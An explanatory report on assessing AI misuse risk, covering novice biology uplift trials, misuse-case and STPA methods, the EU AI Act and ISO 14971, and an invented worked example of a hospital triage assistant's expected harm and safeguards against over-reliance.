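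The draft also explains why a model's effect on one task can be a poor guide to its effect on an attack. Serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. He completes all five about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises his overall chance to 6%. A model that raises his chance at every step to 80%, a factor of 1.6, raises his overall chance to 33%, more than ten times the original figure.

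### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Much of the research that compares people with and without AI is about biology. Most earlier studies tested only planning or finding information, and the few done in a real laboratory were short or had ten participants or fewer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know each participant's group.

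The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval allows for an AI-group success rate from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

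Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

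Almost everyone had expected more. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. Benchmark results had encouraged these expectations. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

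The participants' experience suggests why this ability did not help them more. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices were unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

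### What the trial says about later models

The trial's result reflects conditions in the summer of 2025. It used the best models available then, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. A newer model that made fewer errors in the DNA task, or could use a camera to guide a novice's hands, would remove obstacles that held the AI group back. People are also getting better at using chatbots, and the participants had only four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

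The trial is hard to compare with a real attacker's situation for other reasons too. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and switched off the models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. Both made the work easier than it would be for a lone novice using a public chatbot. However, a terrorist group could have more than eight weeks and could recruit a trained biologist. The trial does not show how much AI would help a biologist, who could spot many of the errors that misled the novices.

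*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), a second study from February 2026, found a much larger effect, but on tasks done on a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat internet-only experts on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The two studies are compatible because answering questions about a procedure and carrying it out in a laboratory are different skills. Together they suggest that in 2025 practical laboratory work was a bigger obstacle for novices than knowledge. How long this remains true depends partly on tools that automate laboratory work, which neither study tested.

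Even a large effect in a repeat trial would not mean an equally large increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. This is an opinion, but it is reasonable to expect the risk to rise less than the improvement, because an attacker must also want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid detection, and the trial measured none of these.

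### Small additions and a growing total

People who favour marginal risk as the test for releasing a model argue that a developer should answer for the harm its model adds. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding a new one barely hinders criminals and deprives everyone else of it, including banks that could use it to detect fraud. A test based on total risk would attribute crimes to the newest model even when people could commit them just as well by telephone.

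The objection to this test is that many small increases in risk can each pass while the total keeps growing. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that raises fraud losses by no more than 15% above what criminals can achieve with existing tools. If ten models appear in succession and each raises losses by 10%, all ten pass, because the regulator counts each released model among the existing tools when judging the next. Losses end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Two companies with equally dangerous models could also each claim that theirs adds no risk because the other is about to release its own.

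This is a strong objection to a baseline that moves with every release, but evaluators don't have to use one. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with different starting points, including hypothetical ones. An evaluator could report both how much a model adds to the tools available today and how much all AI tools together have added since a fixed date. In the example, the increase over current tools would be 10% every time, while the total increase would reach 159%. A company deciding on one release needs the 10% figure, but a government deciding whether banks must change how they approve transfers needs the total, because customers' losses depend on the combined effect of all the tools.

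The fixed date makes the second figure less certain over time, even as that figure becomes more important. After several years, nobody can say with confidence how much fraud there would have been without AI, because criminals and banks will both have changed their methods in response to it. Neither figure determines how much added risk is acceptable. A 10% rise in card fraud and a 10% rise in the chance of a pandemic are equal as marginal increases, but the harm from a pandemic is much harder to reverse than fraud losses, which a bank can refund.

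## How a misuse assessment is carried out

A hospital that wants to use a triage assistant safely has to consider nurses who skip checks, patients nobody tested the tool on, and people who try to cheat it. It can cover them all in one assessment, because the steps are the same whether or not the user means harm:

1. Describe the system's intended use, its users and the setting.
2. List the ways in which people might misuse it.
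3. Estimate how likely each of these is to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be.
4. Test the estimates that are both uncertain and important to the result.
5. Choose safeguards.
6. Record the reasoning, and repeat the assessment when something changes.

Before it sees any estimates, the hospital should also decide how much risk it would accept. According to IEC guidance on ISO 14971, a manufacturer that sets its criteria after seeing the results may let the results influence them.

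### Describing the use, the users and the setting

A good description of intended use is specific enough for a reader to tell when someone has departed from it. "A tool that supports triage" is too vague. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971:2019) lists typical elements of a device's intended use, including the medical indication, the patients, the type of user and the place of use. A description of the assistant might read: "The assistant rates how soon an adult who walks into the emergency department needs a doctor. A trained triage nurse enters the patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, reads the rating and makes the decision." Almost every phrase suggests a possible departure, such as using the assistant for a child or an ambulance patient, or having a receptionist enter the data.

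The team also has to describe the department as it actually operates. NIST's *Map*, part of a playbook for managing AI risks, separates the intended setting from the actual one. For example, the supplier may have assumed two nurses on every shift when the hospital has one. NIST advises organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and perhaps misuse widely deployed tools. It also suggests considering alternatives without AI at this stage, which here would include adding a second nurse.

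*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends drawing the assessment team from product development, operations, user experience, policy, ethics and security. It assigns marketing and sales staff to look for further beneficial uses but not for misuse. That seems a mistake, because sales staff are often the first to hear what customers plan to do with a product.

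### Misuse cases

Software developers often plan a product by writing use cases, which are short descriptions of something useful a user does with the system. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl propose writing misuse cases as well. A misuse case is a completed sequence of actions that causes a loss to the organisation or someone else with a stake in the system. The misuser may act on purpose or by accident.

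Sindre and Opdahl start with the ordinary uses, because a system must have uses before it can be misused. They then add the likely misusers and their actions, and look for links between the uses and misuses. These links matter because misusers can do much of the harm through a system's normal functions. In Sindre and Opdahl's example of an online shop, a crook floods the system by repeatedly registering as a customer.

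Their template has fields for the steps, the conditions that make the misuse possible, the misuser, the worst outcome and the points where someone could prevent or detect it. A shortened version for the triage assistant might look like this:

- **Misuser:** a triage nurse with thirty people waiting and no wish to harm anyone
- **Steps:** she enters the symptoms, sees "not urgent" and accepts the rating without taking measurements
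- **Precondition:** the assistant shows a rating before anyone has entered the measurements
- **Possible detection:** a colleague walks through the waiting room every half hour
- **Worst outcome:** a patient with a heart attack waits three hours

The precondition is especially useful for prevention, because the misuse cannot happen without it. But Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing remedies while the team is still collecting cases. The team need only record that nurses must not accept ratings without measurements, and designers can compare ways of achieving this later.

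A remedy can also lead to new misuse. Alexander, in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, therefore alternates between use and misuse, like moves in a game. If the assistant withholds its rating until it has the measurements, a hurried nurse may enter normal values without measuring them. If the hospital then feeds in readings directly from the monitor, she may stop using the assistant on busy nights. The team can stop when the next misuse would do less harm than those already on its list.

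Barrett and colleagues adapt the method to AI and ask whether, in each case, someone is attacking the system or using it to attack others. For example, a patient who says "chest pain" because he has learnt that the words move him up the queue is attacking the triage assistant, while a fraudster who clones a voice is using a system to attack someone else.

*Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis about one software team, reports that the team found the method easy to learn and use. This is some evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that the team found the misuses that mattered. A team can list only the misuses it thinks of, and it may fill the list with cases such as "a user trusts a wrong answer", which apply to every AI system and suggest no particular safeguard.

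### Guide words and control loops

Guide words help a team find scenarios it would otherwise overlook. Chemical engineers developed this kind of review in the 1960s, under the name hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to work out what could go wrong in a plant. They go through a process step by step and combine each step with words from a fixed list, such as "no", "less" or "late". Car engineers do much the same when they ask whether a driver "does not notice" or "misjudges" something. For the triage assistant, a review might produce these scenarios:

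| Step | Guide word | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the patient's details | Other than | The patient is a child |
| Enter the symptoms | Less | The nurse enters only the main complaint to save time |
| Compare the rating with her own judgement | No | She accepts every rating |
| Compare the rating with her own judgement | Reverse | She decides first, then rewords the symptoms until the assistant agrees |
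| Act on the rating | Late | The patient gets worse after an hour and nobody asks for a new rating |
| Act on the rating | More | Managers also use the ratings to decide how many nurses to schedule |

*Misuse Cases* describes a similar method from safety engineering. Engineers take each function of a system and list its possible failures, their causes and effects, and ways to reduce them. The remedies often involve further subsystems, so the engineers repeat the exercise for those.

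Both methods can miss pressures that come from outside the task. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is better at finding them. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous situations that could lead to them. They then draw the people and machines as a set of control loops, in which each controller gives instructions and receives feedback. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if it:

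- does not come
- comes when it should not
- comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops too soon or lasts too long

Finally, the analysts look for reasons a controller might act this way. In the emergency department, the nurse controls the queue and the managers control the staffing. Suppose the managers get a daily report on waiting times but none on urgent patients whom the department rated too low. When nurses stop checking, the queue moves faster, and the managers may conclude that the department can manage with fewer nurses. A list of nurses' mistakes would not reveal this loop. But STPA takes time and trained analysts, so a small hospital may reserve it for the systems that could do the most damage.

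### Interviews, observation and past incidents

The people who do the work already know many of the shortcuts. If an interviewer asks a nurse whether she follows the rules, she will probably say yes. She is more likely to give a useful answer if the interviewer asks what happens on the worst night of the month, or what she would tell a new colleague.

Observing users can reveal habits that nobody mentions. According to IEC's guidance, usability tests may show that users routinely depart from the instructions, possibly because of a poor working culture, inadequate awareness of the risk, limited knowledge of the consequences, or unclear procedures. The evaluator needs to know which reason applies, because clearer instructions will not change a poor working culture.

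IEC gives the example of a single-use medical device. Its manufacturer added a warning, and tests showed that users understood both the rule and the danger, but that some would probably reuse the device anyway. A manufacturer that had tested only whether people understood the warning would have considered the problem solved. IEC points out that the manufacturer may need a safeguard outside the user interface.

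Past incidents are the easiest source of scenarios, and they prove that something can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens because the database contains only the cases somebody noticed and reported. A patient who leaves the emergency department with a "not urgent" rating and dies at home may never appear in the hospital's records. Few nurses will report their own shortcuts unless they are protected. Barrett and colleagues recommend a reporting channel, such as a web form or hotline, with protection for the people who use it.

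### What the AI Act and the standards require

An organisation's duty to do all this depends on which rules it follows. ISO 14971 applies to medical devices, and Article 9 of the EU's AI Act to systems that are high-risk in law. Two texts have a wider scope. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) is the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard published in May 2025 on how AI affects people and societies. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The four texts treat misuse differently:

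| | Who follows it | Where misuse comes in | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems, by law | When the provider estimates and evaluates risks | The provider reduces the risk, on the better reading of the text |
| ISO 14971 | Manufacturers of medical devices that adopt the standard | When the manufacturer documents the intended use | The manufacturer analyses and controls the risk |
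| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, voluntarily | When the organisation describes the system, and again when it lists impacts | The organisation documents the impacts and the measures against harm |
| NIST's framework | Any organisation, voluntarily | When the organisation maps the context of use | The organisation measures the risk and compares it with its own tolerance |

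Article 9 is legally binding, but the European Commission's text of it first mentions misuse at the step where risks are estimated. A provider has to find a misuse scenario before it can estimate the risk, and the article does not describe how to search for one.

The rules on testing leave a similar gap. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using measures and probability thresholds set in advance to suit its intended purpose. The supplier of the triage assistant could therefore test it only on adults, with nurses who check every rating. Those tests might satisfy the wording of the rules but give the supplier almost no evidence for its estimates of misuse.

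Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 "in view of its intended purpose". The provider of an assistant for adults might conclude that its system is not, but children are still relevant to the duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse. This is a good reason to read the two provisions together.

ISO 14971 is clearer about acting on misuse. According to Emergo by UL, a consultancy, manufacturers must also gather evidence during usability testing that their safeguards against misuse work. Article 9 of the EU AI Act lets providers that already have risk management duties under other EU laws combine the procedures, so the maker of an AI medical device does not need to run two separate ones.

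The draft of ISO/IEC 42005 recommends considering a repeat assessment when the system's use, users, data, performance or surroundings change, and reassessing before making the change. If the hospital planned to extend the assistant to a children's ward, it would do the new assessment first. Barrett and colleagues recommend looking for misuse again at least once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed.

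The draft's definition of foreseeable misuse is narrower than the AI Act's because it covers only the predictable behaviour of *intended* users. On a strict reading, a receptionist who uses an AI assistant meant for nurses would fall outside the definition. An organisation can still record her use under the draft's separate heading for unintended uses.

When evidence is missing, NIST advises organisations to start by measuring the most significant risks and to document those they cannot or will not measure. If mapping a system's risks is prohibitively difficult, NIST suggests considering not using the system.

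### A formula for expected harm

None of these texts prescribes a single formula for combining the probability and severity of harm. For misuse, it helps to divide the probability into parts, because different people control them:

expected harm = the sum, over all the ways of using the system, of frequency × chance of a harmful error × chance that nobody catches it × severity

In symbols:

H = Σᵢ (fᵢ × eᵢ × uᵢ × sᵢ)

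Here *i* is one way of using the system, such as a nurse accepting a rating without checking it. The frequency *f* is how many times a year people use it that way, *e* is the chance of a harmful error each time, *u* is the chance that nobody catches the error, and *s* is the average severity of the harm that follows. The supplier has most influence over *e*. The hospital has more influence over *f* and *u*, since it decides who uses the assistant and how much time they have.

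The formula also works for deliberate misuse if *e* is the chance that the system gives the harmful help a person wants, and *u* is the chance that neither a safeguard nor an intended victim stops that person. Goldstein and Sastry's three stages of evidence help estimate *f* and *e* in such cases.

### An invented example

Suppose a triage assistant handles 100,000 adult consultations a year, and 5% of the patients, or 5,000, need urgent care. The assistant wrongly rates 4% of these, or 200 patients, as not urgent. Nurses who check a rating catch 80% of such errors. If they checked every rating, 40 urgent patients would still wait as if their condition were not urgent.

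If 30% of the ratings go unchecked, 60 of the 200 missed patients get through without a check. Nurses check the ratings of the other 140, and 28 of those patients still get through. The total is 88, more than twice as many as with full checking.

Staff also begin to use the assistant for 4,000 children a year, for whom nobody designed it. Again 5% need urgent care, but the assistant misses 20% of them. If nurses check the ratings as often and as well as they do for adults, the four ways of using the assistant give these results:

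| Way of using the assistant | Consultations | Urgent patients it misses | Share nobody catches | Patients who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, nurse checks | 70,000 | 140 | 20% | 28 |
| Adult, nobody checks | 30,000 | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Child, nurse checks | 2,800 | 28 | 20% | 5.6 |
| Child, nobody checks | 1,200 | 12 | 100% | 12 |

The children, whom a test on adults would miss, add 17.6 to the 88 adults, for a total of 105.6. They make up about 4% of the consultations but 17% of the patients who get through.

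The table counts patients, which amounts to giving each a severity of 1. If one in ten of them suffered a lasting injury, the hospital would expect about 11 such injuries a year. If a missed child usually suffered more harm than a missed adult, the hospital would give the children's rows a higher severity.

The hospital can use the same calculation to compare remedies for the adult patients. A better model that missed 3% of urgent cases instead of 4% would reduce the 88 missed cases to 66. Reducing unchecked ratings from 30% to 10% instead would leave 56. On these numbers, the hospital would gain more from giving nurses time to check than from buying the better model. Using both remedies would leave 42 missed cases, a reduction of 46. This is less than 54, the sum of their separate effects, because the nurses would have caught some of the errors that the better model avoids.

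Before concluding from this result that it should stop using the assistant, the hospital needs to know how well triage works without it. If nurses working without the assistant would miss 3% of urgent adults, or 150 patients, the assistant would be an improvement even with careless use.

### Which number to check first

Some of these inputs will be little better than guesses at first. The evaluator can find out which guess matters most by varying one input while holding the others fixed. Varying the share of unchecked ratings from 10% to 60% raises the number of adults who get through from 56 to 136, while varying the miss rate from 3% to 5% raises it only from 66 to 110. The hospital should therefore find out how often nurses check the ratings before it pays for another test of the model.

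This conclusion depends on the ranges as well as the formula. The range for unchecked ratings is wide because nobody in the example has measured how often ratings go unchecked, whereas the supplier has at least tested the miss rate. After a month of observation, the hospital might narrow the range for unchecked ratings to between 25% and 35%, and the miss rate would then be the more important uncertainty.

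The hospital's logs can show the number of consultations and the patients' ages. They may also show how often nurses accept a rating within two seconds or without entering measurements. These are only signs that a rating went unchecked, because a nurse who took a minute may have been answering the telephone instead of checking the rating. Someone should watch a few shifts and compare what the nurses did with what the logs recorded.

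To measure the miss rate, the hospital can have the assistant rate real patients without showing anyone the ratings. Staff then have to follow up patients who appeared not to be urgent, since the missed cases are among them. This takes many patients. In 10,000 consultations, about 500 patients would be urgent and the assistant would miss about 20 of them. Even with that many consultations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%, which is wider than the range above.

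Logs are least helpful for estimating the share of errors that nurses catch, because nobody records an error they have not noticed. A simulation can measure this share by mixing wrong ratings with right ones. But in this example, a wrong "not urgent" rating for an adult occurs only once in 500 consultations. If one in four ratings in the simulation is wrong, nurses will soon learn to look for errors, and the simulation may overestimate the share they catch in practice. A randomised trial in the emergency department would avoid this problem and show whether patients do better overall, though it would need far more patients and might not reveal which input was responsible.

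### Users who change their habits

A correct measurement can become outdated because people adapt to a tool. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 addressed changes in behaviour over repeated use.

They treat the total effect of an algorithm as the sum of the effect of using it for the first time and the effect of getting used to it. In the triage example, nurses might leave 10% of ratings unchecked in their first week and 60% after a year. A one-week trial would give an estimate of 56 adults getting through each year, but the annual rate would be 136 by the end of the year.

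Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect" as the difference in performance without an algorithm between people who have used it and people who never had it. This would be the right comparison for the Polish endoscopists who found fewer adenomas without AI after it came into routine use. A hospital also needs to know the skilling effect of the triage assistant, because the assistant will sometimes be unavailable.

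A common trial design switches the algorithm on or off at random for each decision, so the same nurse works both with and without it. Habits from the assisted cases carry over to the unassisted ones. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results when users become too trusting, grow tired of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on the algorithm. They propose a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times. This avoids the bias but gives less precise results for the same number of people. The method also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial, but products built on language models often do.

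Nurses may also check a better model less. If they left 60% of the ratings unchecked with the model that misses only 3% of urgent cases, 102 urgent adult cases would be missed, more than the 88 before the purchase. After every major update, the evaluator should therefore measure again how often nurses check the ratings. The evaluator should revise estimates of deliberate misuse even more often.

### Rare harms and false precision

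Rare harms are hard to measure because most studies will contain none. If a hospital follows 1,000 consultations and nobody dies because of a wrong rating, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 100,000 consultations, that rate would mean about 300 deaths. The evaluator can instead study the steps that come before the harm, such as unchecked ratings, which are common enough to count. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, IEC's guidance also allows it to judge the risk by severity alone.

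A steady loss and a rare disaster can also have the same average. One expected death a year could mean one death every year, or a fault that kills a hundred people about once a century. The hospital could prepare for these very differently, so an evaluator should report possible disasters separately instead of adding them to the total.

Multiplying averages also causes errors if the inputs are related. The calculation above assumes that nurses skip checks equally often for all patients. But a hurried nurse would probably skip them mainly for patients the assistant rates as not urgent, and all the missed patients are in that group. Suppose the assistant rates 60,000 of the 100,000 adults as not urgent, and all 30,000 unchecked ratings are among them. Half of the missed patients then go unchecked, and 120 get through instead of 88. The calculation could also give too high a number if nurses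 take more care with patients who look ill.

Many organisations avoid such calculations by scoring probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. This is quick and may be good enough for deciding which scenarios to examine first. But a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, so the product has no clear meaning, and a frequent nuisance and a rare death can both score 5.

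The evaluator should give ranges and state where each input came from. If 10% to 60% of ratings go unchecked and the miss rate is 3% to 5%, between 42 and 170 adults could get through each year. Reporting only the figure of 88 would imply that the hospital knows far more than it does. The evaluator should also explain that most of the range comes from not knowing how often nurses check the ratings, which gives managers a reason to find out.

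## Safeguards, monitoring and the risk that remains

The triage hospital's estimate gives it a reason to act on unchecked ratings. It could put up a poster telling nurses to check every rating, which would cost almost nothing and probably change very little. It could also ask its supplier for software that withholds each rating until the measurements arrive, or pay for a second nurse. Safety engineers have an established order of preference for such choices.

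### Design first, warnings last

Engineers first try to change the design so that the misuse cannot happen. Where they can't, they add protective measures that catch the misuse or limit the harm. They rely on instructions, warnings and training only for the risk that remains. ISO 14971 sets this order for medical devices, and Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets a very similar one. In the European Commission's current text, providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

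Warnings come last because they work only if people read them, remember them and have time to act on them. A restriction in the software works as well on the worst night of the month as on the best. For some of the misuses in earlier sections, the options might be:

| Misuse | Change the design | Add protection | Inform and train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse accepts ratings without measuring | The assistant takes readings from the monitor and gives no rating without them | A colleague re-examines some of the patients rated "not urgent" | A course on the assistant's typical errors |
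| Staff use the assistant for a child | The assistant reads the date of birth and refuses | An alert goes to the doctor in charge | An age limit in the manual |
| A lender reuses an advertising score for loans | The lending software has no access to the score | A reviewer must approve each new use | A note in the model inventory |
| A fraudster clones a stranger's voice | The speaker must read out a random sentence live | The provider suspends accounts that copy many voices | Banks tell customers to hang up and call back |

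A design change is not always the stronger measure. A nurse can get around a required field by typing in normal values. Sometimes no acceptable design change exists. For example, a model can refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write emails at all, so the provider has to depend on access limits and account monitoring. A hospital can seldom rewrite its supplier's software, but it can change its staffing.

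### Making people think first

Researchers have tested several safeguards against over-reliance, with mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

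Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation. Others met one of three "cognitive forcing" measures, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions. They had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. A comparison group had no AI. For finding the right ingredient, the results were:

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
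| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered the share of correct answers when the AI was right, from about 72% to about 67% on a rough calculation from the averages. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing reduces over-reliance on the AI but also leads people to reject some of its correct answers.

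Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If the same effects held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if a mistake caused by wrong advice did at least five times as much harm as a mistake made despite right advice. That may well be true in an emergency department, where a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary examination.

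The table pools the three measures, which did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that answering first works better than waiting. Evidence from doctors doesn't settle this either. Bokov and colleagues describe a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. The two groups scored similarly, which suggests that the order made little difference on average. The kidney specialists who answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion often kept a wrong answer when the model was right, which is the opposite of over-reliance.

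Effective measures can also be unpopular. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to remove the safeguards that work. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking made the best replacement 11% of the time if the design forced them to think, compared with 2% otherwise. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

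### Explanations that do not help enough

Developers often hope that people will spot bad advice if the system explains itself. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged why patients in written cases could not breathe properly. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them.

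The difference of about 2 points between the two biased versions was not significant. Even a difference of 7.2 points, the top of the confidence interval, would leave clinicians doing worse than without AI. The explanations were images marking the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these images showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The clinicians mostly could not use this information.

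Marking images to explain a model's output may add little, even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which doctors might find easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4 itself was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. In cases where its correctness was the same in every format,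 seeing the reasoning made no significant difference.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the format of its answer greatly affected how many radiologists followed it. About 30% did so after seeing either a single diagnosis or the full reasoning, but 80% of those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed the wrong one at the top. Doctors use such lists to keep an open mind, so a designer could easily mistake the list for a safeguard.

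Citations can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when a citation supported the model's answer, compared with 34% when none did. But physicians who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when a citation supported it, compared with 92% when none did. The citations seem to have made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive, although the supported answers may also have differed in other ways.

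*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure moved people's final judgements closer to the AI's suggestion. A second triage nurse would relieve that pressure, while an on-screen explanation would give a hurried nurse more to read.

The evidence for training is weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system only as a potential remedy for automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than lessons about bias. A hospital should therefore not count a training course as a safeguard until it has measured whether nurses catch more wrong ratings afterwards.

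### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If nurses at the triage hospital check nine ratings in ten, the hospital can still expect to miss 56 urgent adults a year. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number or criterion for judging it.

Under the British safety-law standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A simple cost–benefit test would let it stop earlier, as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit. A duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" would not let it stop because of cost.

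Suppose one missed patient in ten suffers a lasting injury, and the health service values preventing one such injury at $1 million. A second nurse would cost $300,000 a year and prevent about three injuries, so all these standards require the hospital to hire one. Having a doctor examine everyone rated "not urgent" would cost another $4 million a year and prevent one more injury. The hospital would have to do this if it had a duty to reduce risk as far as possible, but not under the cost–benefit test. Under ALARP, the answer depends on whether a cost of four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

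Legal scholars disagree about how far the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks. An early draft required them to reduce risks as far as possible. The final text requires them to do so as far as is technically feasible through design, and some scholars conclude that providers may now weigh costs against benefits. Others object that saving money cannot justify violating a fundamental right, such as protection from discrimination.

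A comparison with present practice is easier to explain to patients. In the example, 88 urgent adults were missed with the assistant, even with careless use, while nurses without it would have missed 150. But suppose nurses without the assistant would also miss 3% of urgent children, or 6 a year. With the assistant, 17.6 are missed. The total number of missed patients then falls from 156 to 105.6, but the number of missed children almost triples. Under Article 9(5), a provider could not rely on the total alone, because the residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. The remedy here is easy, since the software can be set not to rate children.

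### The dispute over strictness

Strict controls take time and prevent some good uses. They may also drive people to worse tools. Suppose 1,000 people use a medical assistant and 10 come to harm. A strict control halves the risk for those who stay, but one user in five gets annoyed and switches to an unmonitored chatbot that harms 30 users in every 1,000. The number harmed falls from 8 to 4 among the 800 who stay but rises from 2 to 6 among the 200 who leave, so the total is still 10.

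The opposing argument is about who bears the harm. Naibel Benavides, the bystander who died in the Key Largo crash, had not agreed to trade safety for convenience. A patient in the waiting room does not choose the triage assistant, and a loan applicant may never learn that a score exists. If controls are lax, the provider and the user keep most of the savings while these people take much of the risk. A cost–benefit total can hide this because it counts a driver's saved minute and a pedestrian's injury on the same scale.

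Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different cases. The worry about worse tools is strongest when users mainly risk their own health and have no better alternative, like a patient who cannot afford a doctor. It is much weaker when the risk falls on others. The company raising this worry may also save money by leaving the control out, so the hospital should test the claim by counting how many nurses stop using the assistant after the change. If many do, the hospital should try making the control less of a burden, for example by having readings arrive automatically, before it considers removing the control.

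### Why the assessment continues after release

The first estimates are partly guesses, which the hospital can replace with data once the system is in use. Suppose it assumed that 30% of ratings go unchecked, but now estimates from the logs and a few observed shifts that 45% do. The expected number of missed adults rises from 88 to 112, and the remaining risk, which the managers had accepted, may no longer be acceptable.

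Logs record what users did but rarely what happened to the patient, so the hospital also needs audits. It can draw a random sample of patients whom the assistant rated "not urgent" and find out how they were a month later. Unlike a reporting system, an audit includes cases that nobody complained about.

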